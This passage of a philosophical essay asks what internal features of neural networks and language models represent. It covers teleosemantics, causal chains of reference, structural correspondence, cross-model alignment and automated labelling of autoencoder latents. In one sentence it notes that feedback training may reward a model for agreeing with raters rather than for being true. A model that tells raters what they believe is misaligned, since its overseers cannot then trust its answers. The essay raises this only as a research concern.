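Dretske discussed bacteria from northern seas that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere also means downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone moves one of these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, its magnet pulls it up to the surface and it dies. Ruth Millikan determines what the magnet represents by looking at how the bacterium uses it. Swimming where the magnet points helps the bacterium only if there is less oxygen in that direction, so on her view the magnet represents the direction of oxygen-poor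 water, and in the south it is wrong. On a view that looks instead at what produces the magnet's alignment, the magnet indicates magnetic north and is still right in the south.

Dretske's own theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gives both indication and use a role. An electrician connects a metal strip to a furnace because the strip bends with the temperature. Similarly, Dretske thought, learning can connect an internal state to a movement because of what the state indicates, and the state then has the function of indicating it. The state gets its function from this use, but it can only represent something that it actually indicated.

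Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains what a system's states represent partly by the tasks the system performs. Producing an outcome is one of a system's task functions if the system does so reliably in varied conditions, and if either a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised the outcome or someone designed the system to produce it. A state then represents a condition if the information it carries about that condition helps to explain how the system performs the task. Shea doesn't require a separate part that uses the representation, which suits neural networks because many later components may use the same feature in different ways.

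### What gradient descent selects

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A small example shows how this could give a feature a function. Suppose that a network learns to predict whether a photograph's caption contains the word "horse". A feature has activity f(x) on photograph x, and a weight v controls how much this activity raises the predicted probability p(x):

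$$p(x) = \sigma(v f(x))$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. Let y(x) be 1 if the caption contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, one step of training on N photographs changes v by

$$\Delta v = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_x \big(y(x) - p(x)\big)\, f(x)$$

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

In the earlier set of 1,000 images, the feature is active on a hundred horses and five cows at night. If v starts at zero, the network gives every image a probability of 0.5. If the feature's activity is 1 on those 105 images and 0 on the rest, each horse adds 0.5 to the sum, each cow at night subtracts 0.5, and the other images add nothing. The total is 50 − 2.5 = 47.5, so v increases because of the horses and despite the cows.

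This is close to what Dretske required, and it separates "horse" from "horse or cow at night", which mutual information could not do. Training stops changing v once the network gives all 105 images a probability of 100/105, because the contributions then cancel out. Even then, each horse image pushes v up and each cow image pushes it down, so someone with the finished network and the captioned photographs could still work out which images had supported the feature's influence on the answer.

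The result depends on the captions. If the people who wrote them had also mistaken the cows for horses, the cows would have increased the weight too. The training history would then support the reading "horse or cow at night", or perhaps "what people call a horse". Training also can't distinguish a horse from a horse-shaped patch of pixels unless some photographs show one without the other, such as a photograph of a horse statue captioned "statue".

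Unlike natural selection, gradient descent usually adjusts a single network rather than a population of rivals that reproduce at different rates. This difference matters less for Dretske and Shea, who both count learning from feedback as a source of functions. On Millikan's account, the functions an animal's states acquire through learning derive from the evolved function of its learning mechanism. A network has no evolved learning mechanism, so the nearest equivalent is presumably the engineers' purpose in choosing the training procedure.

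It is less clear that single features have functions than that whole networks do, because a feature is often a direction in activation space rather than a separate part. When several features share the same neurons, the same weights serve all of them, and a change that helps one may disturb another. Training scores the whole network, but this is not a serious obstacle. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, and hearts have functions because of what they contribute to the animal. Gradient descent is more specific than selection, since it calculates a separate correction for every weight.

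Some features may also be by-products, like the thumping sound of a heart, which isn't why animals have hearts. Activations can encode a property that no later layer ever used, in which case training didn't preserve the encoding because of what it indicates. Training an SAE gives a latent a function in the SAE, but doesn't give the corresponding direction a function in the original network. Whether the direction has one depends on whether the network's own training strengthened its effects, which an interpreter has to establish separately.

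### Swampman and a chance copy of a network

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying him and by coincidence turning the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. But neither natural selection nor learning shaped its brain states. According to a strictly historical theory, those states therefore have no functions, and Swampman has no thoughts about anyone.

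Suppose a random number generator writes a file identical to the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. The duplicate network would also have a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and every test that researchers ran on the original would give the same result on the duplicate. On a strictly historical theory, the duplicate's feature refers to nothing, even though the original's may refer to the bridge. An ordinary copy on another server is different because its weights come from the original's training.

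Many people take Swampman as a counterexample because they think he obviously has thoughts. Some teleosemanticists reply that they are explaining what representation is in the actual world, much as chemists discovered what water is, and that intuitions about freak cases are weak evidence. Shea's theory denies Swampman representations only at first. He soon acquires functions, because he begins to learn and some of his behaviour helps to keep him alive. The chance copy would not learn in this way if its developers left its weights fixed. But they might keep the network running because its answers are useful, and that could be enough to stabilise some of what it does.

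The objection for interpretability is that history seems to add nothing to an explanation of behaviour. The original and the copy produce the same answers by the same steps, so anyone who wants only to predict the next answer can ignore where the weights came from. But history affects which answers count as errors, and it explains why the original is right so often, whereas it is an extraordinary coincidence when the copy describes the bridge correctly.

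Nobody will ever come across a copy of a trained network that arose by chance, because the odds against it are too great. A working network is therefore overwhelming evidence that some training took place, but much weaker evidence of what that training was, since two training histories could in principle produce the same weights from data about different things.

### The vector grounding problem

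Language models calculate with vectors, and the vector grounding problem is the question of how those vectors could be about anything outside language. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière gave the problem its name in a 2023 paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*. As Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, explains, they separate reference from several other things that people call grounding: links to the senses, relations among words, mutual understanding in conversation, and links to stored knowledge. They argue that reference doesn't require senses and that relations among words aren't enough for it. It requires two things:

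1. The internal state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing in the world.
2. The system's history of selection or learning gives the state the function of carrying that information.

They think text can supply the causal relation. People today can think about Aristotle even though they are connected to him only through writings and other people's testimony, and a model's connection to Birmingham is indirect in the same way. But Grindrod notes that a model trained on text has only indirect connections, while people can also go and look at Birmingham.

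The function is harder to find. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021, before changing his mind, that predicting missing words is a task about language and not about the world. In Grindrod's account of the 2023 paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière are sympathetic to this worry about models that have only learned to predict text. They suggest three ways in which a model might acquire functions that involve the world:

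- Developers often train the model further on human feedback. If people reward true answers, training adjusts the model to match the world.
- A prompt can include examples of a task, which set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next word.
- Predicting some kinds of text may require the model to learn the standards of a subject. GPT-4 can play noughts and crosses without being told the rules, presumably because it learned them from records of games.

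Grindrod objects to the appeal to human feedback. Models produced impressive text before developers added this fairly minor training step, so it would be odd if the step made the difference between representing the world and not representing it. This objection is reasonable if the question is why the text seems meaningful, but it is less convincing about function, because a small change can determine what something is for. A more serious problem is that raters reward answers they believe, so feedback may select for agreement with the raters, as happened with the reporter that learned to match its teacher. The suggestion about prompts has a different problem, which is that examples in a prompt don't change the weights. It is therefore hard to see what has been selected, unless it is the general ability to pick up a standard from examples.

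The appeal to particular subjects seems the most promising, and it may apply well beyond games. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model only predicts words because its training rewarded predicting words. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, but frogs have states that represent flies because catching flies helped frogs reproduce. Similarly, if a network got better at prediction by tracking where the pieces are on a board, that may be enough to give some of its features the function of indicating those positions.

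Grindrod also imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would probably predict that language well too, so good prediction doesn't by itself prove reference. But the example is consistent with a historical theory, under which one model's features can refer to nothing while a similar model's features refer to bridges and cities.

The problem of proximal causes remains, because the bridge affects the training data only through what people write about it. When writers are right about the bridge, a feature that indicates the facts reduces the loss as much as one that indicates what people write. When writers share a mistake, the model reduces the loss by predicting that mistake. So the history of this first stage of training often doesn't determine whether a feature's function is to indicate how things are or how people say they are.

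### Reference passed on through text

On Saul Kripke's account, people pass a name along a chain of uses that leads back to the thing named, so a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) gives the example of Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence falsely says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

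A language model trained on the same sentence might also repeat it. A sceptic will say that the model has only received strings of symbols, which don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote the string "Peano" because of a chain of uses that goes back to Peano, and that Luke's word gets its referent in the same way. Whether the model's word refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They think models' fluent interaction with people is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

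The main obstacle is Kripke's requirement that someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. If I call my pet aardvark "Napoleon", I have broken the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the intention can't be very demanding, since young children use names successfully without thinking about reference, but they leave open whether models can have it. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states like ours and argues that their words refer anyway, because training preserves the reference that the words had in the data. He claims this for names and for "paradigm terms" such as "water", which apply to whatever is suitably like certain samples.

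Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also think that theories of reference should not depend on features that only humans have. In their main example, an AI system called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. Its developers had trained it to match the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program could have learned to guess people's political views instead, so the meaning of "550" seems to depend partly on where the data came from. They propose that a system can use a name to refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of some body of information in the system's training data.

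This proposal needs a way to group the information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of the model's information associated with the name, the proposal seems to imply that the model refers to the boxer when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. One could answer that the information should be grouped by person rather than by name, but this assumes that the model keeps information about different Muhammads separate, which interpreters would have to check.

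### New names and photocopies

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a model's words might refer the way words on a photocopy do. A photocopier doesn't intend anything, but a copy of a page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. Unlike a photocopier, a model also writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that these can inherit their meaning too, provided that the model's output is intelligible *because* its training data was. A program that picked words at random from a library would fail this condition, even if it happened to produce a sensible sentence.

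They then describe cases that this account can't easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data used it for him. In a harder case, a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts, none of which existed before.

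Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that might explain these references, such as those of the developers, the prompt's writer or the reader, and find problems with each. They argue against the idea that the output gets its meaning from what a reader learns from it by imagining a frog that evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog hasn't said anything in English. They conclude that the cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions of their own, which some theories allow without requiring consciousness.

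Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the whole approach. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases, so nothing in the model could determine which one is meant. In their view, we find the model's output meaningful because we treat it as if a competent speaker had written it.

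The claim about vectors is true only of the model's first step. Later layers revise the vector according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT by Coenen and colleagues, in which the vectors for different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters. This shows that the model has internal differences that could serve some of the purposes for which Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions are necessary, though it doesn't show that the model has intentions.

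They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from the other community's pages, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. The example does show that nobody could tell what a model's words refer to from its weights alone.

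### From output words to internal features

Even if a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, it doesn't follow that any feature inside the model does. Nobody ever named anything with latent 31164353, and no speaker passed it on to another. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what the bank learns about her from that number. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, although the final score does mean something. Rhee similarly objects that theories of inherited reference connect a model's words to earlier human uses but don't explain what inside the model uses that connection.

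Helping a model to write "Peano" isn't enough to make a feature refer to the man. A feature that responds to names beginning with "P" might also help, and it would be odd to say that it refers to him. Being activated by the word isn't enough either, since the word would also activate a feature for the string of letters.

A better reason to extend the word's reference to a feature is that the feature links different ways of mentioning the same thing to the same information about it. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent seems to do this, since both text and photographs activate it, and amplifying it affects what the model writes about tolls and fog. If the bridge is also the dominant source of that information, Cappelen and Dever's principle supports saying that the feature refers to the bridge. Teleosemantics supports the same conclusion if training strengthened the feature's effects because they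 helped the model predict truths about the bridge. Both arguments need a theory of content as well as the experimental results.

If GPT-4 has a feature for Robespierre, a researcher could check whether it is active when the model writes "Marion Starlight", a new name for him, and whether suppressing the feature changes the facts the model gives. A positive result would suggest that the model had attached the new name to an existing feature. This test would not work for the parts of a newly drawn picture, because training can't have produced a feature for those particular objects.

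One could accept Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that a model's words mean nothing because it has no intentions, and still hold that some of its internal features refer. Dretske's bacteria have no intentions either, and teleosemantics was partly an attempt to explain how states as simple as theirs could represent something. Conversely, Grindrod doubts that training on text gives models' internal states the right functions, but thinks that the models' words are meaningful because they belong to a language that people already use.

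### What an interpreter would have to know about training

According to all of these theories, what a feature refers to depends partly on facts outside the finished network, so an interpreter who has only the weights and activations lacks some of the evidence.

| Theory | What the interpreter needs to know | How hard it is to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the feature indicated during training, and whether its effects grew for that reason | Needs the training data and, ideally, versions of the network saved during training |
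| Millikan | Which conditions held when later layers used the feature successfully | Needs the data, the objective and the way later layers use the feature |
| Shea | Which outcomes training or design stabilised, and what information explains them | Partly testable on the finished network, but the history still matters |
| Kripke, as Koch applies him | Where the words in the data came from, and whether training preserved their reference | Often easy for a famous name, but says nothing about features without a further argument |
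| Cappelen and Dever | Which object is the main source of the information in the training data | Easy for a famous object, hard for an unnamed pattern |

For most leading commercial models, outsiders know the training objective only in outline and have neither the full data nor earlier versions of the weights. The developers have much more, though they may not have kept everything. Some companies publish a model's weights but not its training data, as Google did with Gemma 2. A few research models are far more open. Pythia's developers released the training data, the order in which the models received it and 154 saved versions of each model. The Allen Institute for AI has published similar records for its OLMo models. Researchers can use these records to follow a feature from its first appearance and look for the examples that strengthened it.

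An interpreter doesn't always need records of a model's training. We can be confident that the training data of a large language model includes a lot of writing about the Golden Gate Bridge, and that most of it goes back to people who had seen the bridge or read about it. This general knowledge is enough to rule out that the feature refers to a lighthouse. But we can't tell from it whether the feature's function is to indicate the bridge itself or what people say about the bridge, because that depends on how the model was rewarded when the two differed.

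When only the network has picked up a pattern, the interpreter has no such background knowledge. Complete training records would show which examples strengthened the feature, but the interpreter would still have to work out what those texts or images have in common. In the case of the horses and cows, the captions had already sorted the images. Without similar sorting, even a perfect record of training might not enable the interpreter to name the feature's referent, although according to teleosemantics the feature could still have one.

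## Structural correspondence and agreement between models

A map represents a country partly by getting the distances between its cities right. According to the structural theory of content, a set of features similarly represents a domain if relations among the features mirror relations in the domain and the system uses the match. Anyone who can run a network can measure how its features are related, whereas applying a historical theory requires training records that may no longer exist.

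### Three vectors and three cities

Suppose a language model has an activation vector for each of three cities:

$$\mathbf{v}_1 = (1, 1), \qquad \mathbf{v}_2 = (4, 1), \qquad \mathbf{v}_3 = (1, 5)$$

Let *f* map **v**₁ to the capital, **v**₂ to a port and **v**₃ to a mining town.

| Vectors | Distance | Cities | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **v**₁ and **v**₂ | 3 | capital and port | 300 km |
| **v**₁ and **v**₃ | 4 | capital and mining town | 400 km |
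| **v**₂ and **v**₃ | 5 | port and mining town | 500 km |

The distances match at a scale of one unit to 100 km. In general, *f* is a structural correspondence if, for some relation *R* among the internal items and some relation *S* among the things in the domain,

$$R(a, b) \leftrightarrow S(f(a), f(b))$$

for all internal items *a* and *b*. The two relations can be of different kinds. Here *R* concerns distances between lists of numbers, and *S* concerns distances on the ground.

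The three distances between the capital, the port and the mining town all differ, so only one assignment of the vectors to the cities preserves them. Someone with an atlas and the three unlabelled vectors could work out which vector goes with which city. If the port and the mining town were equally far from the capital, and their vectors were equally far from the capital's vector, swapping the labels on those two vectors would fit just as well.

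### Newman's objection

The interpreter in this example relies heavily on the atlas to know which things to consider. Three trees in a field, standing 3, 4 and 5 metres apart, match the vectors as well as the cities do.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that the problem is much worse than this. Bertrand Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world, and Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure we like, provided that it has enough members. For example, we can pair a spoon, a lighthouse and the number seven with the three vectors in any order, and say that two of these things are "*n* apart" if their vectors are *n* apart. The vectors then correspond perfectly to the three things, because we defined the relation to make them correspond. Putnam's permutation argument uses a similar trick.

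If we reply that distance on the ground is a real relation and being "*n* apart" isn't, then something other than structure has to pick out the relations that count. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers Newman by pointing out that the relation inside a language model is already fixed, since researchers measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This answers only half of the objection, because the spoon example left the vectors and their distances alone and invented the relation in the world. Søgaard also requires that the relations be interpretable by people, such as distance in time or being a kind of something. That excludes invented relations, but it relies on people to say which relations those are.

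Once we decide to compare the vectors with distances on the ground, finding that they match is a real discovery. But the match doesn't show that the vectors refer to the cities rather than the trees. A structuralist about numbers can accept this kind of ambiguity in arithmetic, where the structure may be all there is to know, but a city has properties beyond its place in a structure.

### Exploiting the match

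Structural theories exclude the trees by asking what the system does with the correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in setting two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the internal relation. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, in a pattern that happens to match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.
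- **Success relevance.** The system's success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

Rats seem to meet both conditions. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short path while standing still. The conditions also explain why the model's vectors represent the cities and not the reverse. The structural correspondence holds in both directions, but the model uses the vectors to deal with the cities.

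Researchers have found many correspondences in language models. For example, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest but statistically significant match between activations for colour words and the similarities among the colours themselves. There is also some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) extracted a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector elsewhere moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

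Success relevance is harder to establish, because a model trained on text may only be relying on a correspondence with the text. People write about similar colours in similar ways, so a model that captures how people use colour words will also capture similarities between the colours. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people will write. For Williams, which of these counts as success depends on how developers trained the model. But even a model whose only task is to predict text might use a correspondence with the world to do so. For instance, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes.

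He proposes an experiment to tell the two correspondences apart. Texts that mention Australia probably mention Sydney more often than Canberra, so the pattern of word use differs from that of countries and their capitals. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then separately adjust them to fit word use more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

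Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of this experiment. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from two models' activations, and then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test the rival correspondence, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, even though the models had learned only to predict text. The full experiment seems feasible for cities, but like Harding's test for misrepresentation, it requires the researcher to already know the right answers.

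### Meaning without reference

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages two English speakers send each other over it. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It can write sensibly about coconuts but can't pick one out. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text doesn't learn what words mean.

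Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes meaning depends on reference. They think meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be larger than a house, or be a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so our concept can't depend on a list of them. Each is something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Similarly, most of us understand *f* = *ma* as relating force, mass and acceleration, though we can't say much about what forces ultimately are.

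On this view, the label "postage stamp" is correct if the feature relates to the model's features for payment, letters and delivery roughly as our concept of a stamp relates to our concepts of those things. This would explain how a feature could be about Santa Claus, who can't cause anything, because the feature would need only the right connections with features for chimneys, reindeer and presents.

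The theory also bears on features that respond to odd mixtures. We can't tell from a list of activating inputs whether such a feature is a single concept. For example, "prime numbers or apples" could be an arbitrary category, or it could be the topics to discuss with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. We also need to know what the network does with the feature.

If a feature's meaning is its conceptual role, interpreters have excellent access to it, since they can measure the relations among features. But they need labels for "payment" and "letter" before they can recognise the role of a stamp, and labelling every feature at once from relations alone runs into Newman's objection again. It is also unclear which relations determine meaning. If all of them do, two models that disagree about the price of a stamp have different concepts of stamps. Avoiding this result requires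 a criterion for which relations are important.

Piantadosi and Hill allow for reference but call it "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role. They think that having the right relationships allows one to determine the referent. This is plausible for people, who can already recognise many things. The octopus may know that coconuts are brown and hairy, but this won't help it find a coconut unless it can also recognise brown things or hair.

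Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions:

| What language models have | Who holds this view |
|---|---|
| Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Relations of meaning among words, but no reference | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Both, with reference due to structural similarity | Søgaard, in earlier papers |
| Both, with reference due to chains of use | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
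| Relations of meaning among words, with reference only in chatbots that learn from human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |

He rejects the last position because human feedback might leave a model's weights unchanged. The chatbot's words would then refer to things while the identical original model's words would not, which he finds absurd. Someone who thinks representation depends on a network's history will find this less troubling, because they already accept that a chance copy of a network can differ from the original in what it represents.

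Søgaard favours a mixed view, in which some concepts, such as colours, get their referents through structure and others, such as proper names, through chains of use. This seems right, at least for these examples, since colours resemble one another in many different degrees, while nothing about the name "Peano" resembles Peano. He also distinguishes strong reference, which is to the world itself, from weak reference, which is to another representation of the world, such as an image model's activations. He claims good evidence only for weak reference. That evidence consists largely of matches between the internal structures of different systems, so its value depends on what we can infer from such matches.

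### Comparing two models

Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so we can't compare their activations directly. We can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. If *f*(*x*) is a network's activation vector for input *x*, its kernel is the table of similarities between every pair of inputs:

$$K_f(i, j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

Kernel alignment measures how closely two such tables agree. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use images paired with text, giving the image to one model and the text to the other.

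Two models can be perfectly aligned and still have different neurons. Rotating all of a network's activations leaves every entry in the table unchanged but can change what each neuron responds to. To transfer a label from one model to another, an interpreter must therefore also find the rotation, or some other map, that takes the labelled direction in the first model to the matching direction in the second.

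In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that the representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model is trained on images and the other on text. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, interpreters might treat agreement between models as evidence of what the world is like, since many networks may independently arrive at the same structure because the world has that structure.

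### A corrected baseline

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on alignment even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, because with a fixed number of inputs, some popular measures give unrelated models higher scores when their activations have more dimensions. The other reason is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 layer pairs, and the best of 768 chance results will look better than the best of a few.

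The remedy is to shuffle the inputs so that each image goes with the wrong text, and to repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This shows what scores arise by chance. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and 1 is the highest possible score, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

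So an apparently respectable score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. They tested measures that compare the overall geometry of the activations and a local measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Before the correction, scores on one popular overall measure correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability. The correction reduced this correlation to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the local measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on this measure, since unrelated models would share only about 1 per cent of their neighbours.

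As models become more capable, they therefore seem to agree more about which inputs are close to each other, but not about how far apart inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that corrected alignment is weaker when tests require closer agreement in the similarities themselves. Gröger and colleagues call their result a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that shared a whole geometry would also share neighbours.

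A match between nearest neighbours is weaker evidence about which domain the features represent than a match between distances, because many more maps fit a list of neighbours than fit a table of distances. In the example with the cities, the capital would still be the mining town's nearest neighbour if the mining town were 4,000 km away.

### What the models have in common

Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment between models would not settle what they represent, because similar structures can arise without representing the same thing, or anything at all. Suppose that two image models both respond to cows at night as they respond to horses. Their kernels would match for these cows, but this wouldn't tell us whether both models mistake the cows for horses or both represent "horse or cow at night". Shared errors raise the alignment score just as shared successes do. Landau and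 Keren suggest studying what the activations contribute to particular tasks, which would give a standard for telling errors from successes.

The comparison with witnesses also needs care because the models may not be independent, much like witnesses who read the same newspaper. People took the photographs and wrote the texts that the models learned from, and they chose what to record. Some of the vision models in these comparisons also learned from captions. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that agreement between models is robust but reject the Platonic explanation. They suggest the shared structure might come from the algorithms, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth.

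Agreement between models makes it less likely that a pattern is an accident of one training run. It suggests a common cause, but if no one recognises the pattern, that cause could as easily be a habit of writers or a side effect of training as something in the world.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two models have similar enough structures, it should be possible to translate between them without being told which vectors go together. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a single vector. They took a million passages for each encoder, with no passage in both sets, and trained a translator called vec2vec to meet these demands:

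- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
- Two passages should be about as similar after translation as before.

To test vec2vec, the team translated one encoder's vector for a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the other encoder's vector for the same passage. On the kind of text used for training, it was the closest between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. Some encoders were so alike that their vectors matched without translation, but vec2vec also worked well on pairs where untranslated vectors did no better than chance. When the team removed the similarity requirement for one such pair, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero, which suggests that the match depends on shared structure.

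The method is less reliable with unfamiliar text or a different kind of encoder. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent depending on the encoders. With CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, it ranged from zero to 72 per cent. Both sets of training passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so the two encoders had processed similar material, which could have helped the translator.

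Jha and colleagues also inferred facts about the original texts, such as a patient's illness. They could sometimes recognise "alveolar periostitis", a term that never appears in the translator's training data. To do this, they gave the second encoder the names of illnesses and looked for the name whose vector was closest to the translated one. They therefore already knew which illness each of these vectors stood for. Without those labels, the translation would have been just as accurate, but nobody would have learned anything about illnesses from it.

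A few known referents can make structure much more informative. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Aho and colleagues of an artificial learner that started with some words already matched to images. It then received two new words and two new images, and chose the pairing that best preserved their similarities to the matched words and images. Guessing would be right half the time, but the learner was right about 80 per cent of the time with about 21 matched words and about 90 per cent with 83. An interpreter with some well-checked labels might use them to label neighbouring features in the same way, provided the right referents are among the candidates.

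## Labels drawn from the inputs that activate a feature

Labeling 34 million latents by hand is impossible, so most labels now come from a language model that reads passages on which a latent is active and proposes a short description. A second model then uses the description to predict when the latent will be active on other passages. The accuracy of these predictions gives the description a score. A high score means that the description predicts the latent's activity well, but it may not be evidence of what the feature refers to.

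### From annotated pictures to written labels

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which labelled the units of image networks by comparing them with pictures that people had already annotated. The annotators had marked which parts of each picture showed which of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit, the team found the places where its activity was in its top 0.5 per cent and measured how far they overlapped with each concept:

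$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here A is the set of pixels where the unit is highly active and C is the set that the annotators marked with the concept. If a unit is highly active on 80 pixels, the annotators marked 120 as "lamp", and 50 pixels are in both sets, the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33. The team labeled each unit with the concept that had the highest overlap, and counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04.

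People had sorted the pictures before anyone looked at the units, so the researchers could tell what the labels described without relying on the units. But they could only give a unit a label already on the list.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI removed this restriction by showing GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron was most active and asking it to write a description in its own words. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then simulated each neuron, using only the description to guess its activity on every token of some test passages. The team reported scores of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, for over 1,000 neurons. Most scored much lower. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed the scores for a sample of 400 neurons and found an average of 0.160.

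### How the procedure works

Researchers now mostly apply the method to SAE latents, and details vary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical version:

1. They collected up to 15 passages on which the latent was most active.
2. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, to describe what the passages had in common, as in "sentiment terms".
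3. They put together 100 test passages. The latent was active on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which they chose at random.
4. A separate copy of GPT-4o mini, the judge, read the label and predicted for each test passage whether the latent was active.

The detection score is the proportion of correct predictions. If *y*ₘ is 1 when the latent is active on passage *m* and 0 when it isn't, and *ŷ*ₘ is the judge's prediction, then for M passages

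$$S_{\text{detection}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

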